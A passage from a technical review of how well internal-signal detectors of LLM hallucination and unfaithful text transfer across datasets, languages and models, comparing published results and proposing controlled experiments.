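A second closed-book study, *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026), varies the language and the dataset separately. It uses TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; an Arabic translation of TruthfulQA; and HalluScore, a different set of Arabic questions. Its detector is a small neural network that takes as input how much hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, along with statistics about next-token probabilities. GPT-4o labelled the answers.

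The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the six models in the study. Each column shows the training set.

| Test set | English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 71.9 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 62.6 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| HalluScore | 65.0 | 69.9 | 68.1 |

Changing the language lowered scores by 12 to 14 points, even though the questions were translations of each other. Changing the questions but keeping the language lowered scores by 7 points in one direction and not at all in the other. Detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did slightly better on HalluScore than detectors trained on HalluScore itself, which is hard to reconcile with the view that detectors learn only the cues of one dataset.

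The averages hide large differences between models. On Arabic TruthfulQA, the detector for Phi-4-mini scored 78% whether it was trained in English or Arabic. The detector for Silma, a model adapted for Arabic, scored 79% when trained in Arabic but 43% when trained in English.

The HalluScore results are also less certain than they look. Training on Arabic TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore raised the AUROC for Phi-4-mini on HalluScore from 57.0 to 71.8%. But the reported F1 scores imply that the model gave only about 9 correct answers out of 206, so one or two of them could change the AUROC considerably. In the tests across languages, the researchers also rescaled the features separately on the target data, which requires a batch of target responses but no labels.

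### A detector with fewer inputs

If detectors pick up shortcuts because they have thousands of inputs in which to find them, then giving a detector fewer inputs should help. *ICR Probe* uses only one number per layer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, calculate it as follows:

1. For each token in the answer, find how a layer changes its hidden state.
2. Measure how far the change points towards the hidden state of each token in the text.
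3. Compare this pattern with the layer's attention, averaged over heads, for the 20 tokens that receive the most.
4. Average the result over the answer.

If the two patterns match, the change probably came from attention. If they differ, the feed-forward block, which stores knowledge, probably contributed more. A small neural network turns the numbers from each layer into a score.

In cross-dataset tests on Gemma-2-9B, *ICR Probe*'s average score dropped by 8.61%, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for SEP. The advantage over SAPLMA is small, and SEP had the largest drop even though it started from a much lower score. Zhang and colleagues don't give comparable figures for SAPLMA and SEP on the other two models, but their results for *ICR Probe* show which transfers between datasets cause the losses. The table compares the average AUROC, in percent, of transferred detectors with that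 of detectors trained on the target dataset.

| Target | Qwen2.5-7B: trained on target | Qwen2.5-7B: moved | Llama-3-8B: trained on target | Llama-3-8B: moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, SQuAD and HotpotQA, moving between them | 77.9 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 74.2 |
| TriviaQA, moving from the other three | 76.8 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 59.6 |

The detector lost only 3 to 5 points when it moved between the first three datasets, though two of those six moves were easier because HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA. It lost 10 to 14 points when it moved to TriviaQA, which supplied no passage. The missing passage may explain the larger loss, since Goldshtein and colleagues saw a similar division between questions with and without a passage, but the paper on *ICR Probe* doesn't say whether the prompts for the other three datasets included one.

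These results suggest that an internal signal of errors can carry over to another dataset. They don't show that the signal tracks unfaithfulness, because at least one dataset has no document for the text to be faithful to. Chuang and colleagues made the same argument for using few inputs when they supported lookback ratios, but lookback ratios had mixed results when moved between tasks.

### Training on many datasets

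Training on a mix of datasets could help distinguish between the two explanations that CH-Wang and colleagues left open. Adding more datasets should improve detection on a new one if detectors learn a common signal mixed with cues specific to each dataset, but not if every dataset has its own unrelated signs of error.

The reason is easiest to see for a probe that uses the difference between two averages, one of the hidden states for correct responses and one for incorrect responses. Suppose that this difference in dataset k is s + cₖ, where s is the common signal and cₖ is a local cue. A probe trained on equal amounts of data from n datasets learns

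s + (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

If the local cues are equally strong and point in unrelated directions, their average over n datasets shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while s stays the same. The average is 71% as strong as a single cue with two datasets and 16% as strong with 41.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this with 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They held out eight of the datasets, which covered sentence completion, short closed-book questions and summarization. Their linear probe uses the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token.

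A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions and 54.4% accurate on the eight held-out datasets. Retraining the whole model on TruthfulQA gave 79.5% and 56.5%, so the failure to transfer isn't limited to linear probes. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63.3% on the held-out datasets.

Training the probe on many tasks raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%, which Liu and colleagues report is 14 points higher than the earlier single-dataset probe. The number of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and an average of 10 examples per dataset was enough for good results. The common-signal explanation predicts this, because adding examples from one dataset does not cancel the cue specific to that dataset.

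But training on a mixture of datasets doesn't prevent a probe from learning a cue that many of them share. In many of these datasets, GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers, while the right ones were existing reference answers. A probe could gain accuracy on both the training and held-out tasks by recognizing GPT-4-turbo's writing. Chuang and colleagues rejected HaluEval as training data for a similar reason. The 70% figure also averages over tasks with and without documents, so it isn't an estimate of how well mixed training works for detecting unfaithful text.

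On document-based text, CH-Wang and colleagues found that training on a mixture of two tasks gained at most a point over training on the better one alone. This is a weak test, because mixing only two datasets would leave most of the cues specific to each. The conventional detectors that Deng and colleagues trained on a mixture also kept some accuracy on new tasks, but most of those tasks did not include a document.

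Overall, overfitting to the cues of one task or dataset explains the results better than the absence of any common signal does. That absence would not explain why training on more datasets helps with unfamiliar tasks, or why some detectors trained only on summaries work well on questions. The common signal may still be too weak to be useful by itself. In the closed-book tests, it may reflect uncertainty or a wrong answer, which a detector could pick up without using the document.

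## Whether a map between models can replace retraining

If a fitted rule could translate a new model's internal signals into those of an old one, a developer could keep using the old detector without labeling new data. In 2024, Chuang and colleagues seemed to show that this works for lookback ratios. Their detector, trained on Llama-2-7B and moved to Llama-2-13B, scored between 73.5 and 80.6% on given spans. In 2026, Bar-Shalom and colleagues held out the same 13B model and trained on five others, including the 7B model. Their lookback-ratio detector scored barely above chance, at 53.9% without translation and 54.2% with it.

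The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used short windows of text, on which the 2024 detector did only a little better than the 2026 one. The two groups also translated between models in very different ways, and the 2026 method ignores information that a good map needs. Linear maps between hidden states have transferred detectors of other concepts between models with modest losses, but the studies that fitted those maps did not test them on unfaithful text.

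### Matching heads by their averages

Chuang and colleagues ran the same text through both models and used regression to predict each of the 7B model's ratios from all 1,600 of the 13B model's. Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead look for a counterpart to each head with a similar average ratio. With the 13B model held out, their method works as follows:

1. Take the training model with the fewest heads per layer as the reference. Here it is Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers of 16 heads.
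2. Pair layers by relative depth. Layer ℓ of the reference goes with layer ℓ × 40/36 of the 13B model, rounded down, so layer 18 goes with layer 20.
3. Average each reference head's ratio over all its training tokens. Average each 13B head's ratio over the tokens of the one response to be checked.
4. Within each pair of layers, match heads one to one so that the differences between matched averages add up to as little as possible. The *Hungarian algorithm*, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best matching without trying every combination.
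5. Put each matched 13B ratio in its partner's position and apply the classifier, which has learned from all five training models with their heads rearranged in the same way.

This needs no labels and no text that both models have processed, so it can run on a new model's first response. But an average doesn't show whether a head's ratio rises or falls when the text becomes unfaithful. Suppose the reference has two heads in one layer, A and B, and the target has two heads, A′ and B′, that behave exactly like them. Half of the windows are supported.

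| Heads | Ratio in supported windows | Ratio in unsupported windows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B and B′ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The detector gives A a weight of 5 and B a weight of −5. Before the final squeeze, a supported window scores 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 1 and an unsupported one scores −1. Because all four averages are equal, the right pairs match no better than the wrong ones. If the matching puts A′ in B's position and B′ in A's, supported windows score −1, unsupported windows score 1, and the AUROC falls from 100% to 0%.

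The algorithm can err even without an exact tie. If A and B averaged 0.51 and 0.49 over the training data, while A′ and B′ averaged 0.49 and 0.51 in one response, the right pairs would differ by a total of 0.04 and the wrong pairs by nothing, so the algorithm would choose the wrong pairs.

Regression on shared text avoids this mistake. In every window where A is 0.6, A′ is also 0.6 and B′ is 0.4, so in the fitted regression A rises with A′ and falls as B′ rises. The regression could even predict A from B′ alone, because 1 − B′ gives the same value as A′.

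Real models have heads of both kinds. Chuang and colleagues plot the heads' ratios for an answer in which Llama-2-7B added the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". During that phrase, the ratios of the most positively weighted heads fell, while those of the most negatively weighted heads rose slightly. Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't report how often their method pairs heads of opposite kinds, so the size of the problem is unknown.

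*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) makes a similar comparison within one model, moving probes for the limits of the model's knowledge from one language to another. Shifting the hidden states so that the two languages had the same average helped a lot, and a fitted linear projection nearly closed the remaining gap to a probe trained on the target language. Transfer by matching averages was easier there than in LEMON's alignment, because a single model uses the same coordinates for every language.

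### Heads that the matching leaves out

The reference model has only 576 heads, so the matching leaves out 1,024 of the 13B model's 1,600. The matching is also redone for each response, so the same 13B head can be matched to a positively weighted position in one response and a negatively weighted one in the next. This makes scores from different responses harder to compare.

Choosing 16 of the 40 heads in each layer could also hide the signal. If a response is unfaithful throughout and most heads have unusually low ratios, the algorithm would tend to select the heads whose averages still look normal, so the classifier's input might look fairly ordinary.

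The table shows how much the matching helped on each held-out model, along with the results of a detector based on hidden states. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks.

| Held-out model | Lookback ratios | Lookback ratios, matched | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.8 | 61.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.9 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.5 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
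| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 52.4 | 60.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| Mean | 51.5 | 57.1 | 51.4 |

Matching raised the score by 8 to 12.5 points on four of the six models, so the averages contain some information about which heads correspond. The 13B model is one of the two exceptions, but large changes on individual tasks offset each other in its average score. Matching raised its score on data-to-text writing from 48.3 to 54.6% and lowered its score on summaries from 55.3 to 49.5%.

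The unused heads can't fully explain the 13B result, because Llama-2-7B had the same reference model, also lost nearly half its heads, and gained the most. They may explain the fall on Qwen2.5-3B. When that model is held out, the reference becomes Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 heads per layer. Qwen2.5-3B fills only 16 of those positions, and the other 12 stay at zero.

### What else changed between 2024 and 2026

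The largest difference between the 2024 and 2026 tests is the unit of text. Chuang and colleagues also tested their moved detector on eight-token windows, where it scored between 58.8 and 62.4%. This was 15 to 18 points lower than on given spans, with the same models, map and source of text. On windows, the 2024 scores are only 5 to 8 points above the 54.2% from 2026, compared with 19 to 26 points on given spans.

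A better map also could not raise the window scores much. Detectors trained directly on the 13B model's ratios reached only 60.4 to 63.7% on the same windows, so the regression had preserved most of a weak signal.

The number of training models is a less likely explanation. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained detectors on one model at a time. After training on Llama-2-7B alone, lookback ratios averaged 55.1% on the other five models without matching and 55.0% with it. Across all six choices of training model, matched ratios averaged 53.1%, 4 points less than with five training models, so extra training models seem to help the matching. However, the paper doesn't give a separate score for transfer from the 7B model to the 13B model, and mixing in other families could still have hurt that transfer.

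The source of the text also differed. In 2024, the 13B model processed responses generated by Llama-2-7B, whereas in 2026 it processed its own. As a result, the kinds of error matched the detector's training data in 2024 but were new in 2026. In both years, the detector had to work from a different model's attention.

The datasets and labels also differed. Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels on news summaries and answers to questions for both training and testing. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used RAGTruth, which also includes data-to-text writing. People labelled the 13B model's test responses, but Qwen2.5-32B labelled the responses of three of the five training models. If a classifier learned Qwen's labelling tendencies, that would not raise its score on human labels.

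Poor training labels can't be the whole explanation. LEMON learned from the same labels and scored 75.5% on the 13B model, or 67.2% without token probabilities. The model's attention on these windows therefore contains a usable signal. The lookback detector could have missed it because the ratios summarize attention too crudely, because one linear classifier can't work for several models, or because the matching paired the wrong heads.

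A lookback detector trained on the 13B model's own RAGTruth labels would help separate these explanations. If it scored about 55%, the problem would lie in the ratios and no map could help much, whereas a score of 70% would mean that the translation had lost most of the signal. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained such detectors but report their scores only as averages over all six models and three tasks.

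The published results therefore show that the unit of text accounts for most of the gap, and they give some evidence that the number of training models isn't the cause. They can't separate the effects of the translation method, the writer, the dataset and the labels, because all four changed together.

### Hidden-state detectors that had no map

The hidden-state detector in *LEMON* averaged 51.4%, but this doesn't show that hidden states can't transfer, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't fit a map between the models. They took layer 24 from every model, padded each hidden state with zeros to 5,120 numbers, and reduced the result to the 128 combinations that varied most across the training data. This matched coordinate 500 of one model with coordinate 500 of every other, although the order of coordinates is arbitrary. The layers didn't correspond either, as layer 24 is 86% of the way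 through Qwen2.5-7B and 60% of the way through Llama-2-13B.

Deng and colleagues tested conventional detectors on padded hidden states, and the detectors scored near chance. These scores are also not evidence against a linear map, which would learn how the coordinates of two models correspond.

### Linear maps between hidden states

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested such maps on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran neutral text through a source model and a target model, then fitted a *ridge regression*, which penalizes large coefficients, to predict the source's hidden state from the target's. This map and the source probe combine into a single linear probe on the target, as with the lookback-ratio map.

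Probes transferred through the map kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. For example, if a probe trained on the target model scored 80%, or 30 points above chance, a transferred probe that kept 85% of that margin would score 75.5%. Without a map, raw hidden-state probes moved between model families usually lose nearly all of the margin.

The probes detected whether an answer in TruthfulQA was true and whether a Yelp review was positive. Neither judgment requires comparing a claim with a document. The models read ready-made answers and reviews, so the test varied only which model read the text.

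A map can carry over a probe's shortcuts along with anything useful it has learned. Liu and colleagues found that a probe trained on TruthfulQA did much worse on other datasets. A probe could therefore keep 90% of its advantage on TruthfulQA after a map moves it to another model and still fail on a new dataset.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained two maps together between pairs of models from the same family, one in each direction, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and transferred to Pythia-160M by mapping, without retraining, was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself.

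To use a small model's probe on a large model, a developer maps the large model's hidden states into the small model's space. Chen and colleagues measured how well such maps preserve hidden states by having the receiving model finish the computation from the mapped states. Mapping from Gemma-2-9B down to Gemma-2-2B raised the 2B model's next-token prediction loss by 8%, while mapping up raised the 9B model's loss by 39%. Loss also rose less in the downward direction for the other two pairs of models. A detector may therefore be easier to move from a small model to a large one than the reverse, although it can use only the information that remains after mapping into the small model's space.

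A map with a low average error may still lose the signal a particular detector needs. Chen and colleagues found that features related to meaning transferred differently from those related to text structure. Vectors that make a model respond in another language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. A signal of unsupported text could also transfer well or poorly.

Separately trained models can share a lot of structure even when they have learned different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a rotation from an English model to models of French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, then inserted the rotated hidden states into the other model to transfer facts such as a country's capital. This succeeded 66 to 85% of the time, compared with 76 to 98% when the inserted states came from the same model. Between English and German, the same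 rotation also worked for six other kinds of fact. This supports the idea that models differ partly in the coordinates they use, but transferring the name of a capital is a different task from detecting claims that a document doesn't support.

### The text needed to fit a map

All these maps use *paired data* instead of labels, meaning hidden states or attention ratios that two models produce for corresponding text. This data is easy to collect for open models, because any text can go through both. The method can't be used with a closed model such as GPT-4, because its internals aren't available.

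Hidden states are harder to pair when two models use different tokenizers. Models in the same family usually split text into the same tokens, which allowed Chen and colleagues to pair hidden states token by token. Models from different families split text differently, a problem Sadeghi and Becker avoid by using only the hidden state at the last token of each text. A detector that flags individual spans would have to pair tokens that cover the same characters, or average the hidden states over the same stretch of text in both models.

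A map fitted on neutral text might also fail to preserve the differences that matter for faithfulness, because neutral text gives no examples of an answer that departs from a document. Chuang and colleagues needed documents and responses because lookback ratios are only defined when the text is divided into context and answer. Unlabelled responses from the intended task seem the safer choice for hidden states too.

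It isn't obvious which layers to map. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) suggests predicting each layer of one model from all the layers of another, but says that such a map would take a lot of compute to train. A map from all the layers of Llama-2-13B to one layer of Llama-2-7B would have about 840 million coefficients, compared with 21 million for a map from one layer and 1.6 million for the lookback-ratio map.

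A developer who wants to move only one linear detector can use the old detector to score a batch of unlabelled responses, then train a new detector to predict those scores from the new model's signals. This gives the same result as fitting the whole map, provided that any ridge regression uses the same penalty for every coordinate. It is much simpler, but the new detector will also learn the old one's mistakes.

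Both approaches need the old model for fitting. A developer who still has it could skip the map and run the new model's responses through the old model and its detector. In tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, such a detector scored only about 2 points lower on text from a model whose output was not in its training data. A map avoids running a second model on every response, but that saving in computation has to justify any accuracy the map loses.

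### An experiment that would settle the question

RAGTruth already contains most of what a decisive test would need, because people labelled responses by Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B to the same inputs. Researchers could train a lookback-ratio detector and a hidden-state probe on the 7B model's responses, then compare these ways of detecting errors on new documents:

- the 13B model reads the text, with heads matched by the Hungarian algorithm and the 7B model as the reference;
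- the 13B model reads the text, with a ridge regression fitted on unlabelled responses to other documents;
- the 13B model reads the text, with a detector trained on human labels for that model;
- the 7B model reads the text, with the original detector.

Each comparison should cover responses written by both models, with separate scores for given spans and for windows. Repeating the comparisons with Mistral-7B in place of the 13B model would test whether a map works across model families. Varying the number of unlabelled responses from a hundred to several thousand would show how much paired text a map needs.

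If regression scored close to the detector trained on human labels and matching didn't, the translation method would be a likely cause of the poor result in 2026. If the detector trained on human labels also scored about 60% on windows, lookback ratios would be the limiting factor. If regression worked on the 7B model's responses but not on the 13B model's own, the cause would be the change in which model wrote the responses. If the original detector on the 7B model beat every map, a map would be worth using only where running the 7B model takes too much compute.

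## Whether a transferred detector uses the supplied context

A detector can score just as well on a new model, task or domain even if it never compares the text with the document. Unsupported claims tend to come with other signs, such as low confidence from the model that wrote them, extra length, or a style left by the method used to produce the false examples. A detector that relies on these signs will transfer well if they also accompany errors in the new setting, but it will miss a fluent and confident claim that the document contradicts.

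Rathmayr and colleagues, for example, trained their probes only on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, where the probes scored between 83.7 and 94.3% on question answering. Three of the four did better there than on RAGTruth. The researchers treat this as some evidence that the probes track more than RAGTruth's labelling rules. But GPT-3.5 wrote HaluEval's false answers and people wrote the correct ones, so the probes might be detecting some other difference between the two, such as length. Ranking responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 71.2% on RAGTruth's questions, and flagging long answers would also help on HaluEval if GPT-3.5's answers are longer.

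Response length explains little of the result on RAGTruth as a whole. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the best probe's AUROC fell from 89.4% to 88.1%. Other cues are harder to rule out because nobody has a full list of them.

### Testing the answer by itself

One way to find out how much a detector could learn without the document is to take the document away. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, do this for two kinds of internal signal: how hidden states change, and how the predicted next token changes from layer to layer. The model reads a finished answer instead of writing one, and it receives one of three inputs:

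- the answer alone;
- the question and the answer;
- the question, the document and the answer.

If a detector works as well with the first input as with the third, it can tell the true answers from the false ones without the document.

The experiment has two controls. The first shuffles the labels, which should reduce any detector to chance unless information has leaked into the test. The second, "hash answers", presumably replaces each answer with a meaningless code, which keeps the answers distinct but removes their wording. The controls indicated that the answer-only signal comes from the answers' natural wording rather than simple leakage.

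The results depended heavily on who wrote the false answers. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given each question, document and correct answer, and wrote a false answer of a specified type. Detectors given only the answer did nearly as well in this case as those given the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers and there is no document, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question gave modest but consistent gains.

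PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, gave an intermediate result. With the full input, a hidden-state detector reached an *AUPRC* of 97%. This measure combines precision and recall, and a random detector's score equals the share of positive cases. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the margin above that baseline. If half the answers were false, the baseline would be 50% and the answer alone would score 50 + 0.806 × 47, or about 88%.

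The 80.6% figure measures how well false answers can be detected from the answer alone. A detector given the full input may rely on the answer to a different extent, since it could catch many of the same false answers by comparing them with the document. Still, the audit is a good reason to distrust high scores on false answers written on request, such as those in *A Single Direction of Truth*.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) comes closer to showing what a trained probe uses, because it keeps the probe fixed and changes the model's input. It removed the questions, ran the model on its answers alone, and gave the resulting hidden states to the probe. The probe's predictions shifted substantially for one group of answers and hardly at all for another, so a single probe can depend on the question for some answers and on the answer itself for others. The experiment did not test the effect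 of removing documents.

### How the benchmark was built

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that the way researchers build benchmarks explains much of the reported progress in this field. The paper tests 22 detection methods on six datasets, using up to 12 models. It reports that four of the datasets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by comparing their wording.

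Their main control measures how similar the false answer's vocabulary is to the reference answer's, without access to the model's internals. They mark a detector as suspect if its AUROC is no more than 5 points above the control's. For the highest scores, they also shuffle the labels 30 times and resample the data to estimate the uncertainty. The table gives AUROC in percent for Llama-3.3-70B on three of the datasets. DRIFT is the paper's own detector, a linear probe on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers.

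| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 96 | 91 | 47 |
| SAPLMA | 54 | 91 | 46 |
| HaMI (trained on several sampled responses) | 86 | 87 | 46 |
| Classifier on token probabilities | 87 | 76 | 52 |
| SEP | 56 | 67 | 49 |
| HaloScope (no labels) | 50 | 67 | 51 |
| MIND (labels derived from the model's uncertainty) | 48 | 67 | 51 |
| Variance of hidden states over ten responses | 69 | 82 | 78 |
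| Text-only control | 98 | 77 | – |

The best evidence for the argument is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 96% to 62% when it was rerun on responses that the model wrote freely. HaMI and the token-probability classifier also did well on HaluEval but fell to near chance on RAGTruth. SEP, HaloScope and MIND were already near chance on HaluEval, so benchmark construction can't have inflated their scores there.

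SAPLMA and DRIFT performed well on HaluBench, averaging about 88% across the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu credit the training on labelled examples and the use of upper-layer hidden states, which both detectors share. DRIFT's layer differences seem to matter little, since joining the hidden states of upper layers worked equally well. But neither detector performed well on RAGTruth, the dataset in the study where people compared a model's own responses with a document. The text-only control scored 77% on HaluBench, although the paper's prose gives its score as about 50%, so wording may account for part of the 91%.

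The near-chance results on RAGTruth contradict those of Rathmayr and colleagues, whose probes scored 88 to 89%. The amount of data is a likely reason. *PARALLAX* uses 500 RAGTruth responses for training and testing combined, and DRIFT has 49,164 inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 training responses and still had to guard against overfitting. *PARALLAX* also claims that every method scored between 43 and 57% on RAGTruth, but its table gives 78% for the variance method.

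The control also needs the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use wouldn't have, and a detector that matches the control's score may still be using a different cue. SAPLMA scored only 54% on HaluEval, so a supervised probe won't necessarily exploit having both answers in the prompt. I think the study is good evidence that HaluEval's construction inflated some scores, but weak evidence that internal detectors detect nothing on RAGTruth.

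### Confidence and attention in LEMON

LEMON's RAGTruth responses contain errors that models made naturally, rather than false answers written on request. LEMON could still depend mostly on confidence, since it receives token probabilities as well as attention. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this by removing one input at a time. The table shows the average AUROC, in percent, over the six held-out models.

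| Detector | Heads kept separate | Heads exchange information |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and token probabilities | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Attention only | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| Token probabilities only, trained | 64.5 | – |
| Token probabilities only, untrained | 59.8 | – |

The full LEMON detector beats untrained token probability by 9.6 points. A detector trained on the probabilities alone beats it by 4.7, so about half of LEMON's lead doesn't require attention. A pattern of probabilities over several windows is evidently more informative than the probability of one window.

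Attention seems to add information. If the two inputs gave independent, bell-shaped scores, detectors that score 64.5% and 65.6% separately would reach about 71% together. LEMON's 69.4% is close to that, so the attention signal is probably not just another measure of low confidence. The gain from adding attention to the trained probability detector was 10.2 points on Llama-2-7B and 8.4 on Llama-2-13B, but only 1.4 to 3.3 on the Mistral and Qwen models.

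Even where attention helps, it may not show whether the document supports a claim, because LEMON doesn't separate the document from the rest of the prompt.

### LEMON on questions without a document

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also applied their six trained detectors, without adjustment, to ten models that answered questions from memory. LEMON averaged 67.7%, and the version in which heads exchange information averaged 67.4%. Token probability, which needs no training, averaged 53.8%. The six detectors gave similar results, so the choice of training models mattered little.

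The test sets are small, with 53 to 100 responses per model, and one model strongly affects the average. On a chat version of Pythia, token probability scored 36.3% and LEMON 77.0%. Without that model, LEMON's average lead falls from 14 to 11 points. On Phi-4-mini, LEMON scored 55.1%, below token probability at 59.7%.

These results suggest that LEMON learned a general signal of error. It was trained only on text based on documents, yet it scored almost as well on text with no source document, where it can't have been comparing claims with a source. It could have been detecting the model's uncertainty, or a pattern of attention that appears when a model is making something up.

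Despite these results, LEMON could still be using the document when there is one, because a detector can combine a general error signal with a signal of support from the document and lose only the second when no document is supplied. The two averages also come from different models, questions and labels, so their similarity doesn't show that the loss was small. LEMON might have scored well above 67.7% on the closed-book questions if it had been trained on similar ones.

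GURI, which uses only the model's output, fell close to chance when it moved between questions with and without passages. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on at least 100,000 short answers without documents, labelled by their word overlap with a reference answer. These probes scored 64.2% to 72.3% on RAGTruth, compared with 87.9% to 89.4% for probes trained on RAGTruth with its documents. The gap fits the idea that a general error signal provides only part of what a detector needs. But the two sets of probes also differed in their layers, numerical precision and limits on overfitting. In addition, a detector can score about 72% on RAGTruth's test responses just by recognizing which ones are data-to-text.

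### Changing the document and keeping the answer

A better test keeps the answer fixed and edits the document so that the correct label changes. For example, Llama-2-7B wrote that a restaurant in Santa Barbara keeps the same hours all week, which the business record contradicts. Editing the record to give the same hours every day makes the claim supported without changing its wording. A detector that checks whether the record supports the claim should then give the claim a lower suspicion score.

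Pairing each of two documents with each of two answers makes the test stricter. In the invented example below, the documents list a café's opening time as 7 and 9 respectively, and a higher score means the detector rates the answer as more likely to be unfaithful.

| Record | Answer | Correct label | Detector using only the answer | Detector checking support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at 7 | Opens at 7 | Supported | 0.3 | 0.2 |
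| Opens at 7 | Opens at 9 | Unsupported | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Opens at 9 | Opens at 7 | Unsupported | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Opens at 9 | Opens at 9 | Supported | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each answer is supported once and unsupported once, so a detector that uses only the answer has an AUROC of exactly 50%. The same would be true of a detector that used only the document. Style, length and topic can't help, because they are the same for both labels.

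*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a useful way to make such documents. It makes two copies of a passage and replaces the same fact in each copy with a different invented value of the same type, so a model can't recognize the right answer from memory. The paper uses these pairs to test a model's answers, not a detector.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran the closest existing test of internal probes in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave a model a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a claim, such as "The children are wet". Linear probes then estimated the probability that the claim was true. They kept the claim the same and either affirmed the premise, called it incorrect, replaced it with an unrelated one, replaced its text with random characters, or removed it.

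The next table gives average probabilities, in percent, for logistic probes trained without premises on Llama-2-7B. EntailmentBank contains school science questions, and SNLI contains descriptions of pictures.

| Dataset | Affirmed premise's effect on the claim | Premise affirmed | Premise called incorrect | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Supports it | 78 | 59 | 50 |
| EntailmentBank | Contradicts it | 24 | 41 | 50 |
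| SNLI | Supports it | 67 | 71 | 50 |
| SNLI | Contradicts it | 31 | 28 | 50 |

The probes clearly respond to the premise, even though they were trained without one. On EntailmentBank, they also respond to whether the premise is labeled correct. On SNLI they don't, and labeling a supporting description incorrect slightly raised the probes' estimate that the claim was true. The SNLI result would be expected if the probes react to related words in the prompt rather than to its meaning.

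Irrelevant text also changed the scores. On average, an unrelated or scrambled premise had 0.9 to 1.1 times the effect of the real one. Training with premises present lowered the ratio to between 0.5 and 0.7, which is still high for irrelevant text. These are averages of ratios, so cases where the real premise had little effect may be raising them.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the premise's content matters. Schouten and colleagues shifted the hidden states of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B toward "false" without changing the text. The probability of supported claims fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and the probability of contradicted claims rose.

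*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of probe. The researchers trained it on isolated terms to distinguish medical treatments from other things, then replaced a treatment in clinical evidence with the word "toaster". After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified "toaster" as a treatment. A control text of similar length, made of random sentences from clinical trials, did not have this effect. The probe's output therefore depended on what the document said about toasters, not just on its medical vocabulary. But classifying a word is much easier than deciding whether a document supports a claim.

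CH-Wang and colleagues also altered the source behind a finished description, but only to make training data. None of these studies moved a detector to a new model and then reversed the label by changing the document. RAGTruth's business records would suit such a test because editing one field can reverse a label. Researchers could train a detector on several models' answers and summaries, then test it on edited records with a model not used in training. They should also edit irrelevant fields, such as a phone number, to check that the score does not change.

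The test would need a detector trained on token probabilities for comparison, because a model's confidence also depends on the document. If the record says that the café opens at 9, a model given "opens at 7" will usually assign the 7 a low probability. A detector based on confidence could therefore pass the test without otherwise comparing the claim with the record. It would be most likely to fail on errors that the model made confidently when it had the original record, so the test should score those cases separately.

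Detectors that directly measure how much a model uses the document would need the same test. *LUMINA* uses a distance between probability distributions to estimate how much a model draws on the document, and changes in predicted tokens across layers to estimate how much it draws on stored knowledge. But a model can use a document and still misstate what it says. For example, the answer that gave the wrong weeks for the best ultrasound pictures took both numbers from the source passage.

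## What must be refitted when a detector is moved

The cost of moving a detector depends on what the move has damaged. If the detector still ranks unfaithful spans above faithful ones but gives higher scores overall, a new threshold is enough. If it relied on the cues of one dataset, no threshold will help. From cheapest to most expensive, the repairs are:

1. Reset the threshold. This corrects for a shift in the scores or a change in how common errors are. A rough version needs no labels.
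2. Rescale the scores so that they work as probabilities again. This usually needs some labels from the target.
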